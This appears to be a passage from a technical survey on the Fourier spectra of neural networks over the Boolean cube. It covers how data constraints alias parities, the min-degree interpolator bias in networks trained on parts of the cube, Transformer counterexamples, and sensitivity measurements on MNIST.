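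If the data include every string that satisfies the constraints, the function's values on the data fix only the sum of the coefficients in each group (with a minus sign for any parity aliased with a reversed sign). The function's values off the data determine how that sum is divided within the group. Setting them to 0, as in Reing and colleagues' five-bit example, divides the sum equally.

Suppose every string in the data has an even number of -1s. The parity of all $n$ bits has the highest degree on the cube, but it equals 1 on these data, so multiplying by it changes no values there. The multiplication turns the parity on $S$ into the parity on the bits outside $S$. A parity of degree $n-1$ therefore agrees with a single bit on the data, and every function on the data has an extension of degree at most $n/2$. Some computer systems, for example, store seven bits with an eighth check bit,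 chosen to make the number of ones even. A network that outputs the check bit on valid bytes might be copying it or computing the parity of the other seven bits.

Images have even shorter constraints, because some pixels never change. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) analysed the MNIST training images in black and white. It excluded the pixels that are always black and needed only 674 terms to cover all single-pixel effects, so about 110 of the 784 pixels are constant. Multiplying a parity by any selection of these constant pixels can change only its sign on the training images. Each parity therefore matches more than $10^{33}$ others there, up to sign, and their degrees differ by up to about 110.

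### Relations among more than two parities

An extension can fail to be unique even when no two parities coincide. Take the strings of 15 bits with at most one -1. No nonempty parity is constant on these 16 strings, but 32,768 parities cannot all be linearly independent on 16 points. The parity of all 15 bits is +1 on the string without a -1, and -1 on the other 15 strings. The function

$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{15} - 14$$

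has the same values there. One of these functions has degree 15 and the other has degree 1. Off the data they are far apart. On the string of fifteen -1s the parity is -1 and the sum is -29, and their mean squared difference over the cube is 212.

Abbe and colleagues prove that every function on the strings with at most $r$ bits equal to -1 has exactly one extension of degree at most $r$ to all strings. There are as many such strings as there are parities of degree at most $r$. The extension can be written as a weighted sum of products of at most $r$ of the variables $(1-x_i)/2$, each of which is 1 if $x_i = -1$ and 0 otherwise. The string with no -1s determines the constant term. If the remaining strings are taken in order of how many -1s they contain, each one makes exactly one new product nonzero, and the function's value on that string determines the product's coefficient.

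The degree can remain open even if the data fill most of the cube. Abbe and colleagues also consider the majority of three voters when voters 1 and 2 never both vote -1, which leaves six of the eight strings. Then $(1-x_1)(1-x_2) = 0$, or $x_1x_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Substituting this into the cubic term of the majority gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3\right),$$

which has degree 2 instead of 3. It equals the majority on all six strings. On the two missing strings, where the majority is -1, it gives 1 and -3.

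### One-hot codes

Exactly two of the three bits in a colour's code are -1, so $x_1x_2x_3 = 1$. The bit for blue therefore equals the product of the bits for red and green. This makes "the object is blue", which has degree 1, equivalent to "the red and green bits agree", which has degree 2, for every real colour.

In a code for $m$ categories, the product of all the bits is always $(-1)^{m-1}$, and their sum is always $2-m$. Any two bits also satisfy

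$$x_ix_j = -1 - x_i - x_j,$$

since at most one of them is +1. Applying this repeatedly turns any product of bits from the same code into a sum of single bits. Using bits written as 0 and 1, Moran and Rashtchian (2015), in *Shattered Sets and the Hilbert Function*, make the same point directly: every function on one-hot strings is linear, with each bit's coefficient equal to the function's value for that category. Ferrere and colleagues call the interactions that appear between bits of the same code fictitious.

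Any function of several one-hot encoded categorical variables can be written as a sum of products that each use at most one bit per variable. GB1 sequences have four positions, so every function on valid sequences has an extension of degree at most 4, even though the 80 input bits allow parities of degree 80. A function of degree at most 4 would therefore match a network's output for every protein even if the network's uniform spectrum had most of its weight at degree 40. The mushroom descriptions have 22 categorical variables coded in 116 bits, so the corresponding limit is 22.

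With one-hot codes, the data also don't determine how the output is split between the constant and the single-bit terms. Biologists who model proteins and DNA call such ambiguities gauge freedoms, a term from physics. *Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) gives the smallest example. A sequence has one position, which holds either A or B, and the model's output is a constant plus an effect for the letter present. If the output is 0 for A and 2 for B, the constant can be any number $z$, with effects of $-z$ for A and $2-z$ for B. More data would not help, because A and B are the only possible sequences. A researcher has to add a rule, such as requiring the two effects to sum to zero, which makes the constant equal to the average output, $z = 1$.

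The choice of rule can change how a model's score for a real protein is divided among its terms. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, fitted a model with a constant, 80 single-letter effects and 2,400 pair effects to binding measurements for nearly all GB1 variants. The model gives the natural sequence a score of -0.21 on a logarithmic scale. If the effects have to sum to zero, this score is the sum of a constant of -4.68, single-letter effects totalling 2.32 and pair effects totalling 2.15. If the effects are measured as changes from the natural sequence, the constant is -0.21 and the other terms contribute nothing. Both versions predict the same score for every variant. Under the first rule, interactions account for almost half of the natural sequence's advantage over the average one, but that share depends on the choice of the average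 as the reference as well as on the predictions.

### Aliasing in designed experiments

Statisticians use the same algebra when they plan experiments. A factorial experiment sets each of several factors, such as temperature and pressure, to a low or high level, coded as -1 and +1. Testing every combination of three factors takes eight runs. A fractional factorial design tests only some of the combinations, so some effects cannot be told apart. The statistician David Finney described this as aliasing in 1945.

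*Confounding (also called aliasing)*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, describes four runs in which the third factor's setting is always the product of the first two. Statisticians write this constraint as $I = 123$, where $I$ is a column of ones. Multiplying by 3 gives $3 = 12$, because any column times itself is $I$, and similarly $1 = 23$ and $2 = 13$. These are the groups from the three-bit case. An experimenter who tries to calculate the third factor's effect, $c_3$, from these runs gets $c_3 + c_{12}$, the sum of that effect and the interaction of the first two factors. For the function $f_a$, this sum is $a + (1-a) = 1$, whatever $a$ is.

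The four omitted runs satisfy $I = -123$, and the same calculation on them gives $c_3 - c_{12} = 2a - 1$. The experimenter can solve for $a$ by using both halves. A researcher can do the same with a network by feeding it strings that never occur in the data, but the split between $x_3$ and $x_1x_2$ then depends on the network's outputs for those strings.

The count given earlier also applies to groups with more factors. The textbook chapter *Fractional factorial designs* lists the groups for five factors, A to E, under the constraint $I = BCDE$. The 32 effects form 16 pairs. For example, A coincides with the interaction of all five factors, B with CDE, and BC with DE.

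Experimenters get useful results from such designs because they choose the constraint. They usually assume that a few effects of low order dominate, which NIST calls sparsity of effects, and pick a long constraint so that the effects they care about coincide only with high-order interactions. Nobody picks the constraints of a natural dataset. A constant pixel is a constraint on one bit, and two pixels that always match are a constraint on two, so even single-bit effects may be aliased with the constant or with each other. Sparsity of effects is also an assumption about the omitted runs. An engineer may know enough about a process to make it, but for a network it is a claim about off-data behaviour that needs its own evidence. (Some methods for explaining language models choose their masks to produce aliasing on purpose, as a later section describes.)

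Aliasing can also be partial. One well-known design tests 11 factors in 12 runs, and each factor's column is correlated with those of 45 of the 55 two-factor interactions but equal to none of them. In most datasets, many parities are related in this way. Replacing part of one coefficient with part of another then worsens the fit to the data only slightly.

### How many terms can fit any outputs

A surrogate fitted to data can also match the network simply because it has many terms. We can form a matrix with one row for each distinct string in the dataset and one column for each parity of degree at most $d$. A surrogate of degree at most $d$ can exactly match every possible list of outputs if and only if the rank of this matrix equals its number of rows. Moran and Rashtchian study this rank, called the Hilbert function in algebra, and define the interpolation degree as the smallest $d$ that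 meets this condition. The rank cannot exceed the number of rows or columns.

| Dataset | Bits | Rows | Parities of degree at most 2 | Lowest degree with at least as many parities as rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST training images | 784 | 60,000 | 307,721 | 2 |
| kr-vs-kp | 35 | 3,196 | 631 | 3 |
| Mushrooms | 116 | 8,124 | 6,787 | 3 |
| avGFP | 233 | 54,025 | 27,262 | 3 |
| GB1 | 80 | 149,361 | 3,241 | 4 |
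| SGEMM | 40 | 241,600 | 821 | 5 |

For MNIST there are five times as many parities of degree at most 2 as training images, so a degree-2 surrogate may be able to match almost any outputs on those images, including outputs drawn at random. The count alone does not prove this, because the parities may not be independent on the data. For example, if 97 of 100 bits are constant and the other three take all eight combinations, only seven of the 5,051 parities of degree at most 2 are independent on the data, and no combination of them gives the product of the three free bits. MNIST also has constant pixels, and excluding them leaves about 227,000 parities. Showing whether 60,000 of these are independent would require calculating their rank on the training images.

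For GB1, a degree-2 surrogate cannot match most lists of outputs. Only 2,243 of its 3,241 terms are independent. The 760 products of two bits at the same position reduce to single bits, and Posfai and colleagues' formula for gauge freedoms removes another 238 terms.

The rank also gives a baseline for $R^2$. If the outputs are random, a least-squares fit with $p$ independent terms, including the constant, to $N$ rows has an average $R^2$ of $(p-1)/(N-1)$. With 2,243 terms and 149,361 rows, this is 0.015. In their earlier paper, Ferrere and colleagues fitted a degree-2 surrogate to a network trained on GB1, without holding out any rows. They reported an $R^2$ of 0.66 on the full dataset, very little of which chance can explain.

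The baseline matters more for the MNIST analysis, where Ferrere and colleagues approximated a network's predicted probability that an image shows a 3. They added interactions between neighbouring pixels to the single-pixel terms and computed the fit on the 60,000 training images.

| Terms | $R^2$ for the network | Average $R^2$ for random outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 674 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 2,500 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
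| 5,000 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

The first 674 terms clearly capture something about the network, but the last 5,000 are less convincing. Adding 5,000 columns of random numbers would have raised $R^2$ from 0.83 to about 0.845, half the reported gain. With 60,000 independent terms, $R^2$ would be 1 for any network.

This is why on-data fidelity has to be measured on held-out inputs, which come from the data distribution but are not used in the fit. Suppose a degree-2 surrogate matches the network on all 60,000 training images. If a new image's row in the matrix is not a linear combination of the training rows, another degree-2 surrogate could match the network on all the same images and output any number on the new one. The perfect fit therefore gives no information about the new image. Comparing the surrogate with the network on many held-out images does give such information,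 and it requires no labels because the network supplies the outputs.

Held-out inputs cannot determine the degree, however, because they obey the same constraints as the rest of the data. In the three-bit case, $x_3$ and $x_1x_2$ both have a fidelity of 1 on any number of held-out inputs. They differ only on strings with $x_1x_2x_3 = -1$, which never occur in the data.

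## Controlled experiments: networks trained on part of the Boolean cube

Many extensions fit the same data, but training a network produces only one of them. Researchers can find out which one when the cube is small. A 15-bit cube, for example, has only 32,768 strings, so they can train a network on some of them, then run it on all of them and compute its entire spectrum.

Abbe and colleagues call this test generalization on the unseen. They withhold a region of the cube, such as all strings that start with two -1s, and train on every string outside it until the network fits them almost perfectly. More data of the same kind would not help, so the outputs on the withheld strings depend only on the network's design and the training procedure. They hypothesize that networks tend to end up at or near the min-degree interpolator. They proved this for a few simple models and tested it on others,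 mostly in experiments from 2022 to 2024.

### Why high-degree parities need larger weights

The main theorem is about random-feature models. These are networks with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values, so that training changes only the output weights $a_i$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x + b_i).$$

Here $m$ is the number of hidden units, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are random numbers with variance $1/n$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. If the output weights $a_i$ all start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error ends at the output weights that fit the data with the smallest sum of squares. These weights then determine the network's outputs on the rest of the cube.

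Each hidden unit is itself a function on the cube and has its own spectrum. Because the random weights treat all bits alike, every parity of degree $k$ has the same average squared coefficient in a unit. There are on the order of $n^k$ such parities, and by Parseval's identity their squared coefficients add up to no more than the unit's mean squared output, which stays bounded as $n$ grows. Each one can therefore be at most of order $n^{-k}$. A parity that is faint in every unit takes large output weights to build up. With very many units, the cost of producing a function $g$ is, up to constant factors,

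$$\sum_S n^{|S|}\,\hat g(S)^2 .$$

Each additional degree multiplies the penalty on a coefficient by about $n$. For large $n$, any reduction in the penalty at a high degree outweighs the increase at lower degrees, so the extension with the smallest total penalty approaches the min-degree interpolator. The theorem holds when the target and the withheld region depend on a fixed number of bits while $n$ goes to infinity.

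It also requires an activation that produces all the relevant degrees at full strength. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, produces odd degrees from 3 upwards only weakly, so a parity of degree 3 can be as hard to produce as one of degree 4. Abbe and colleagues showed this with the target $x_0x_1x_2 + x_0x_3x_4x_5$, numbering bits from 0 and keeping $x_0$ at +1 during training. With the activation $(1+z)^6$, the model learned $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4x_5$, as predicted. With ReLU, it dropped $x_0$ from the first term but split the second equally between $x_3x_4x_5$ and $x_0x_3x_4x_5$.

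### Three tests on 15 bits

For the main experiments, Abbe and colleagues used three targets.

| Target | Withheld strings | Share of the cube withheld | Min-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0x_1 - 1.25x_1x_2 + 1.5x_2x_0$ | $x_0x_1x_2 = -1$ | 1/2 | $x_2 - 1.25x_0 + 1.5x_1$ |
| $x_0x_1$ | $x_0 = x_1 = -1$ | 1/4 | $x_0 + x_1 - 1$ |
| Sum of the 15 products of three neighbouring bits, with the bits in a ring | $x_0 = x_1 = x_2 = -1$ | 1/8 | The same sum, with $x_0x_1x_2$ replaced by $1 - x_0 - x_1 - x_2 + x_0x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_2x_0$ |

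The experiments used a random-feature model with 8,192 hidden units and a 12-layer Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The reported coefficients are averages over ten runs of each experiment. In all three tests, both models learned functions very close to the min-degree interpolator, and the coefficients of the replaceable high-degree terms were close to zero.

On the first target, such a network can output minus the correct value on every withheld string, because the min-degree interpolator does. As in the previous section's three-bit case, replacing a product of two bits with the third bit changes nothing on the training half of the cube but reverses the sign on the withheld half.

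In the second test, all four combinations of the two relevant bits fit in a table.

| $x_0$ | $x_1$ | In training? | Target $x_0x_1$ | Learned $x_0+x_1-1$ | Square of learned output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| +1 | -1 | yes | -1 | -1 | 1 |
| -1 | +1 | yes | -1 | -1 | 1 |
| -1 | -1 | no | +1 | -3 | 9 |

The total spectral weight is the average of the last column, $12/4 = 3$, and the three coefficients of size 1 give the same total. The withheld quarter supplies 9 of the 12, or 75%. Without the constant term, it supplies half of the remaining weight. All of the target's weight is at degree 2, where the learned function has none. Someone who read only the spectrum would conclude that the network adds two bits and does not use their product, although its output equals the product on every training string.

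The same calculation works for a parity of any $k$ bits when the strings in which those bits are all -1 are withheld from training. The min-degree interpolator then has $2^k - 1$ coefficients, each of size 1, and equals $2^k - 1$ in absolute value on the withheld strings. Those strings make up $2^{-k}$ of the cube and contribute $1 - 2^{-k}$ of the spectral weight. For $k = 3$, an eighth of the strings contribute 87.5% of the weight, and for $k = 10$, fewer than one in a thousand would contribute 99.9%.

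The large outputs also lead to large errors. In the third test, the replacement for $x_0x_1x_2$ equals 7 on the withheld eighth, where the product itself is -1. An error of 8 on one string in eight gives a mean squared error of 8 over the cube, and the Transformer's measured error was 8.14. Abbe and colleagues then repeated the run with the same training labels and an added penalty for changing the output when the bits of a random string are shuffled. The random strings came from the whole cube, so the penalty also acted on the withheld region, but it did not reveal the correct outputs there. The error fell to 0.95 and the spectrum changed greatly, with the network recovering most of the $x_0x_1x_2$ term.

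### Majority with two voters who never both vote -1

The same calculation works for the previous section's degree-2 replacement for the majority of three voters, which is the min-degree interpolator when voters 1 and 2 never both vote -1. It outputs 1 and -3 on the two unseen combinations, so its squared outputs add up to 10 there, compared with 6 on the six seen combinations. The withheld quarter of the cube therefore accounts for $10/16$ of the spectral weight, or 62.5%. The total weight is 2, twice that of majority itself, with 3/2 at degree 1 and 1/2 at degree 2.

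Abbe and colleagues tested this on 40-bit strings in which three of the bits were the voters, training on 32,768 random strings. The random-feature model learned the interpolator, and the Transformer learned a function close to it. Two other architectures learned more of the majority function's cubic term. No model recovered the majority function, although it is symmetric in the three voters and the interpolator is not.

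### Parities and longer inputs

Neural networks often fail on problems longer than those in their training data. Abbe and colleagues study a version of this failure in which the network must learn the parity of all $n$ bits from strings with at most $r$ bits equal to -1. The number of -1s serves as the length because parity is the product of the bits, and a +1 leaves the product unchanged.

The only extension of parity with degree at most $r$ has constant term $\binom{n-1}{r}$, up to sign. Parity takes only the values +1 and -1 and has no constant term, so by Parseval's identity the extension's mean squared error over the cube is more than $\binom{n-1}{r}^2$. For 15 bits and training inputs with at most six -1s, this bound is $\binom{14}{6}^2 = 3{,}003^2$, or about nine million.

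The 9,949 strings with at most six -1s make up 30% of the cube, but they would contribute less than a ten-millionth of the interpolator's spectral weight because its outputs grow so fast on the other strings. On the string of fifteen -1s, where the parity is -1, the interpolator outputs 242,815.

This bound applies to the min-degree interpolator, and a trained network's error may be much smaller. Abbe and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. They trained it on strings with at most 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 bits equal to -1, and on the whole cube. As the limit fell, the coefficient on the full parity shrank and the low-degree coefficients grew. The theory predicts changes in these directions, but the experiment doesn't show that the network's errors were anywhere near nine million.

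### Freezing one bit

The simplest way to withhold part of a cube is to keep one bit at +1 throughout training. Every parity that contains the frozen bit $k$ then has an alias one degree lower, and the min-degree interpolator ignores the bit. In their 2022 paper, Abbe and colleagues found a simple formula for the resulting error:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - f_{-k}(x))^2\right] = \mathrm{Inf}_k(f),$$

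where $f_{-k}$ is the target with bit $k$ set to +1 and the average is over the whole cube. To see why, compare the two spectra. Wherever $f$ has a coefficient on a set that includes $k$, $f_{-k}$ moves it to the set without $k$. Each move changes two coefficients, so it contributes twice the squared coefficient to the squared error, and half the total is the influence of bit $k$.

The formula makes the hypothesis easy to check without computing a whole spectrum. Abbe and colleagues checked it this way on pointer value retrieval functions. In these functions, the first few bits encode a number that points to a window of neighbouring bits, and the output is the parity, majority or minimum of the bits in that window. The table gives errors averaged over 20 runs with 20-bit inputs, where four of the bits form the pointer. MLP-Mixer resembles the Transformer but uses small MLPs in place of attention.

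| Function of the window | Window size | Influence of the frozen bit | MLP error | Transformer error | MLP-Mixer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.118 |
| Parity | 3 | 0.188 | 0.206 | 0.198 | 0.329 |
| Majority | 3 | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.194 |
| Majority | 4 | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.094 |

The MLP and the Transformer stay within about 10% of the prediction. MLP-Mixer's errors are about twice as large. On a smaller task, it also had nonzero coefficients on terms that contain the frozen bit. Using these terms can reduce the error if the target contains them. But most of the target's terms may not involve the frozen bit, and then any nonzero coefficient on their higher-degree aliases adds to the error.

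The ranking of architectures differs between the two papers. On the staircase function $x_1 + x_1x_2 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{14}$, only the MLP's error was close to the influence. The Transformer's error was further off, and its coefficients showed a weaker bias toward low degrees. In the later 15-bit tests, the Transformer followed the hypothesis closely and the MLP did not. The papers used different targets and different Transformers. The 2022 paper used a decoder, the type used for generating text, while the 2024 paper used an encoder, in which every position can use information from every other.

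### Partial solutions

For the product of two bits with the (-1, -1) pattern withheld, every extension that uses only those two bits has the form

$$(1-\alpha)(x_0 + x_1 - 1) + \alpha\,x_0x_1 .$$

Abbe and colleagues call $\alpha$ the leakage. It is 0 for the min-degree interpolator and 1 for the original target. On the withheld quarter the output is $4\alpha - 3$, which has the wrong sign when $\alpha$ is below 0.75.

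Random-feature models should show a small leakage when $n$ is finite. If the penalty on a coefficient of degree $k$ is exactly $n^k$, the total penalty is smallest at $\alpha = (2n+1)/(n+1)^2$, which is 0.12 for 15 bits and 0.05 for 40. The true constants depend on the activation, but Abbe and colleagues found less leakage in these models at 40 bits than at 15. The leakage of the other architectures stayed about the same.

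MLPs leak noticeably, and so do mean-field networks, which are very wide two-layer networks scaled so that the hidden weights can change substantially in training. Larger learning rates increased the MLP's leakage, but it stayed below 0.5 at every rate at which training worked. The output on the withheld quarter was therefore between -3 and -1, and those strings still supplied more than a quarter of the spectral weight.

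Some Transformers depart much further from the min-degree interpolator. In a causal Transformer, each position can use only the positions before it, as in language models. Abbe and colleagues trained one on products of two out of 16 bits, with one of the two frozen at +1. They omitted positional embeddings, which tell the network where each bit is in the string. The leakage was at most 0.06 for most placements, but it was 0.55 for $x_0x_1$ with $x_0$ frozen and 0.47 for $x_{14}x_{15}$ with $x_{15}$ frozen. Adding positional embeddings reduced these two values to 0.17 and 0.01.

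At a leakage of 0.55, the learned function is $0.45x_1 + 0.55x_0x_1$. It equals $x_1$ on the training half of the cube and $-0.1x_1$ on the withheld half, so the withheld half accounts for 1% of the spectral weight. For the min-degree interpolator $x_1$, it accounts for 50%. Both functions fit the training data, and the difference between them came from a detail of the architecture and the positions of the two relevant bits in the string.

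### An AND function that the min-degree rule gets wrong

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, built a test in which the min-degree interpolator makes the wrong prediction. The target is the AND of 20 bits, written as 0 and 1. A training string is all ones half the time and otherwise has a single 0 among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits are always 1. In the test strings, the single 0 can occur only among those last five.

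The min-degree interpolator is 1 minus the number of zeros among the first 15 bits. It ignores the last five bits, so it gives 1 on every test string. This is right only for the all-ones string, which comes up half the time. Zhou and colleagues trained a decoder Transformer on this task, and it got every test string right.

Zhou and colleagues explain the result by arguing that degree is the wrong measure of simplicity for a Transformer. They instead measure simplicity by the length of a program in RASP-L, a small language designed so that each line fits into at most one Transformer layer. A single line can search the whole input for a 0. Leaving out the last five positions would take extra instructions without improving the fit to the training data. This argument does not apply to MLPs, and they report that the result does not hold for MLPs either.

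In reply, Abbe and colleagues called this a boundary case, because the target depends on every input bit. They trained networks on the product of four bits with one frozen, and varied the number of irrelevant bits. With no irrelevant bits, the Transformer almost recovered the full product. When they added a few, the coefficient on the full product fell rapidly and the network learned the min-degree interpolator. These results make the reply plausible, but the experiment used a parity rather than AND, so it does not show how irrelevant bits would affect Zhou and colleagues' result.

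The AND test is also narrower than its 100% accuracy suggests. There are only 16 different training strings, and the test adds five new ones. It does not cover the more than one million other strings in the cube, which all have two or more zeros. Five strings are enough to show that the network was not the min-degree interpolator, but not to determine its spectrum.

### Inputs with more than two values

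Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, asked whether the rule survives when the inputs are not bits. They gave a Transformer 15 inputs with values -1, 0 or 1 and the target $x_1x_2$. In every training example, at least one of the two relevant inputs was 1. The lowest-degree function that fits is again $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. The Transformer instead settled very close to

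$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-x_1^2)(1-x_2^2) + x_1x_2 + x_1 + x_2 - 1\right],$$

which has degree 4. The polynomial looks complicated, but on all nine combinations of values it is simply the smaller of the two inputs.

The AND of several bits is also their minimum, so in both counterexamples the Transformer behaved like a minimum on the new inputs that were tested. This fits the view that a function can be simple for a Transformer and still have a high degree. But in the 15-bit test with the target $x_0x_1$, the encoder Transformer learned the sum, even though the minimum, which corresponds to a leakage of 0.5, would also have fit the training data.

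Some of the difference may come from how the networks were trained. Pushkin and colleagues trained until the coefficients settled, at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, while the earlier Boolean experiments stopped once the error was low. At the lower rate of $10^{-5}$, which had led to the min-degree interpolator on bits, the coefficients had not converged after six million steps, though the product term seemed likely to become the largest.

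Random-feature models also lose the guarantee when inputs are real-valued. With $x_1$ always equal to 1 and a constant target of 1, the obvious solution is the constant, but of five activations, only the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, led to it. With the other four, between a fifth and nearly half of the output came from $x_1$. On bits, different parities are uncorrelated in the random units, so each coefficient has a separate penalty. With more input values, the penalties are no longer separate, and a higher-degree solution can have a lower total penalty.

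### Training on uniform samples

In all these tests, part of the input space is missing from the training data. If the training strings are instead drawn uniformly from the whole cube, no two parities are aliased under the training distribution, so enough samples determine every coefficient. A preference for low degrees then affects which coefficients a network finds first and how many samples it needs.

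In *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023) found that networks learn low-degree coefficients more readily and pick up low-degree terms that the target does not contain. They added a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the network's Fourier coefficients, which favours spectra with few large terms, whatever their degree. To limit the computation, they group the coefficients and penalise the group totals. The penalty improved predictions on four real datasets, which is evidence that a preference for low degrees can worsen predictions on real data as well as on withheld parts of a toy cube.

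Parities of many bits are the extreme case. Abbe and colleagues could not train an MLP to learn the parity of 30 bits with up to 100,000 uniform samples. The MLP learned it when they presented the same samples in order, starting with the strings that have the fewest -1s. At each stage the network can fit the data with a polynomial of limited degree, which it only has to extend at the next stage.

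In the 2022 paper, Abbe and colleagues proved a more general limit for uniform training. It depends on noise stability, the average of $f(x)f(y)$ when $y$ is a copy of a random string $x$ with each bit flipped with a small probability $\delta$. Flipping bits this way multiplies the contribution of a degree-$k$ coefficient by $(1-2\delta)^k$, so a function with most of its weight at high degrees has a noise stability near zero. If it shrinks faster than any power of $1/n$, gradient descent with a little random noise cannot learn the function in a reasonable number of steps with a network of reasonable size. (The proof adds irrelevant bits to the input so that the starting weights cannot already contain the answer.)

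A trained network might have little weight at high degrees for two reasons. The target may be too hard to learn even from uniform data, or functions of different degrees may fit the data and training may produce one of low degree. Freezing a bit or withholding a pattern isolates the second reason, because the network fits all its training strings.

### Theory that assumes the bias

By 2025, some theorists were treating the preference for low degrees as a starting assumption. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) ask when a network recovers the hidden variables that generated its data. They write all variables as bits and assume that training minimises the total degree of the functions the network composes. Under this assumption, a network trained on a single task gains nothing by recovering the hidden variables first, because a direct solution never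 has a higher total degree. With many tasks, the network can reuse the recovered variables. Doing so gives a lower total degree than solving each task directly if the savings in degree across tasks add up to more than $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of hidden bits.

These theorems show what would follow from a low-degree bias, but they add no new evidence that networks have one. Zhang and colleagues cite the earlier experiments as evidence of the bias. Their assumption is broader than what those experiments tested, because it adds up the degrees of the separate stages inside a network, while the experiments measured only the degree of the final output.

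### From small cubes to real datasets

In the three main tests, the training strings filled between one half and seven eighths of the cube, whereas the chess dataset kr-vs-kp fills less than a ten-millionth. The majority experiment on 40 bits used 32,768 training strings, an even smaller fraction of the cube, but they were drawn at random from three quarters of it, so the data support was still most of the cube. Of the controlled experiments, the AND test has by far the smallest support, 16 strings out of a million, and there the Transformer did not follow the min-degree rule.

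In the toy experiments, only two or three bits also determine whether a string is withheld, and the remaining bits take every combination of values, as the random-feature theorem requires. In a real dataset, constraints such as one-hot codes and correlated pixels leave few bits free to vary independently. The frozen-bit experiments are the closest match to real data, since a pixel that never changes is a frozen bit. However, they froze one bit at a time, whereas about 110 pixels are constant in the MNIST training images.

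Another difference is that the main experiments trained networks to predict an unbounded number. The 75% share depends on the network returning -3 for a target that is only ever +1 or -1. The output of a classifier that returns probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 on withheld strings, so it can't match the min-degree interpolator wherever the interpolator's value falls outside that range. The classifier's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, are unbounded, but training does not fix them to exact values.

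The experiments can't be scaled up directly because nobody can run a network on all $2^{784}$ images, but sampling can test a prediction of the hypothesis. If degree-2 polynomials can match any outputs on the MNIST training images, which the previous section left open, a network that followed the min-degree rule would have no spectral weight above degree 2.

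## Measurements on networks trained on natural data

One can estimate a network's total influence by running it on random strings before and after flipping a random bit and comparing the outputs, without computing any Fourier coefficients. Dividing the total influence by the variance of the outputs on random strings gives the average degree of the nonconstant spectral weight, $\bar d = I(f)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$.

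Measuring this number for a network trained on black-and-white MNIST images would test the prediction that the network has no spectral weight above degree 2, since that would imply $\bar d \le 2$.

Almost every random string is noise, so $\bar d$ depends on how the network behaves on noise. If the output there is nearly constant, most of the weight is at degree 0. If each pixel also has about the same effect whatever the other pixels are, the remaining weight is mostly at degree 1. If a pixel's effect depends strongly on the other pixels, more of the weight is at higher degrees. The share of the nonconstant weight above degree 1 is at most $\bar d - 1$.

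| Function of 784 black-and-white pixels | $\bar d$ |
|---|---|
| A weighted sum of single pixels | 1 |
| The majority of 783 pixels | about 22 |
| A separate coin toss for every image | about 392 |
| The parity of all 784 pixels | 784 |

A function can have a high average degree even if flipping any one pixel rarely changes its output. For the majority function on 783 pixels, a flip changes the result less than 3% of the time, but summed over all the pixels this gives an average degree of 22. Majority is the sign of a sum whose average degree is 1, so a network's raw score and its yes-or-no decision can have very different spectra.

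### Steadier outputs near the training data

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) compared how trained networks respond to small input changes near the training data and far from it. They motivate the comparison with an example showing that a function's complexity depends on the inputs considered. The function $x^3\sin x$ looks more complicated than $x$, but it is almost exactly 0 between -0.01 and 0.01.

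Their main measure is the norm of the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each class probability with respect to each pixel. The squared norm is the sum of the squared derivatives, and it determines how much the probabilities move when every pixel receives a little random noise. It is the continuous counterpart of total influence, with derivatives in place of bit flips. They also counted how often the network moves from one linear region to another. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same hidden units are on, so the region changes whenever a unit switches on or off.

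Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and averaged both measures along three types of ellipse in the space of images:

- a random ellipse, on which every point is an image of Gaussian noise with about the same overall size as the training data
- an ellipse through three training digits of different classes, which passes through blends of those digits in between
- an ellipse through three training digits of the same class, whose blends look more like real digits

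Both measures dropped sharply near the training digits and stayed level along the random ellipses. The network was less stable between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class. In a two-dimensional slice through another network's input space, the training points lay in areas with few region boundaries after training.

Part of the drop in the Jacobian norm comes from converting scores to probabilities. Novak and colleagues derive that if the raw scores are about equally steep everywhere, the derivative of the correct class's probability $p$ is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, so the derivative is about 250 times smaller for the confident prediction even if the scores are just as steep. The region counts also fell near the data, and they do not depend on this conversion.

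The steadiness also depends on how long training lasts. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) placed a small frame of points around an input and counted the hidden units that switch on or off within it. Around data points, this count typically fell, rose and then fell again, while region boundaries gathered near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. For a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the final fall began after about 10,000 training steps, long after the network had fitted its data. They report a similar late fall in a Transformer trained on modular addition and in a GPT-style model trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that the count is typically lower when training penalises large weights more strongly.

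These results favour the possibility that the network is rough away from its training data, but only relative to its behaviour near real digits. A network can be much less steady on noise than near real digits and still have a low average degree on noise.

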